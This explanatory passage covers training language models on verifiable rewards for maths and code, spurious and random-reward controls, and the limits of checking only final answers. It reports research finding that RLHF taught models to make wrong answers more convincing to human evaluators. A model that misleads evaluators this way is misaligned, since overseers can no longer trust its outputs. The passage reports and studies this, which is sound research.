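For maths and programming, developers can avoid a model grader by rewarding only correct final answers or programs that pass their tests, so a polished but false solution gets no reward. This training has been very effective, though a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even spurious rewards produced large gains. Chang and colleagues tried random rewards for general instructions, which raised one Qwen model's average by 1 point and lowered the other's by more than 4. A random reward is therefore a useful control, like the random passages in the tests of question-answering systems.

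Checking only the final answer does not measure the quality of the explanation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On programming tasks, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

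A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning and receive the same reward. Most writing has no single correct answer to check, so developers still need people or model graders to evaluate it.
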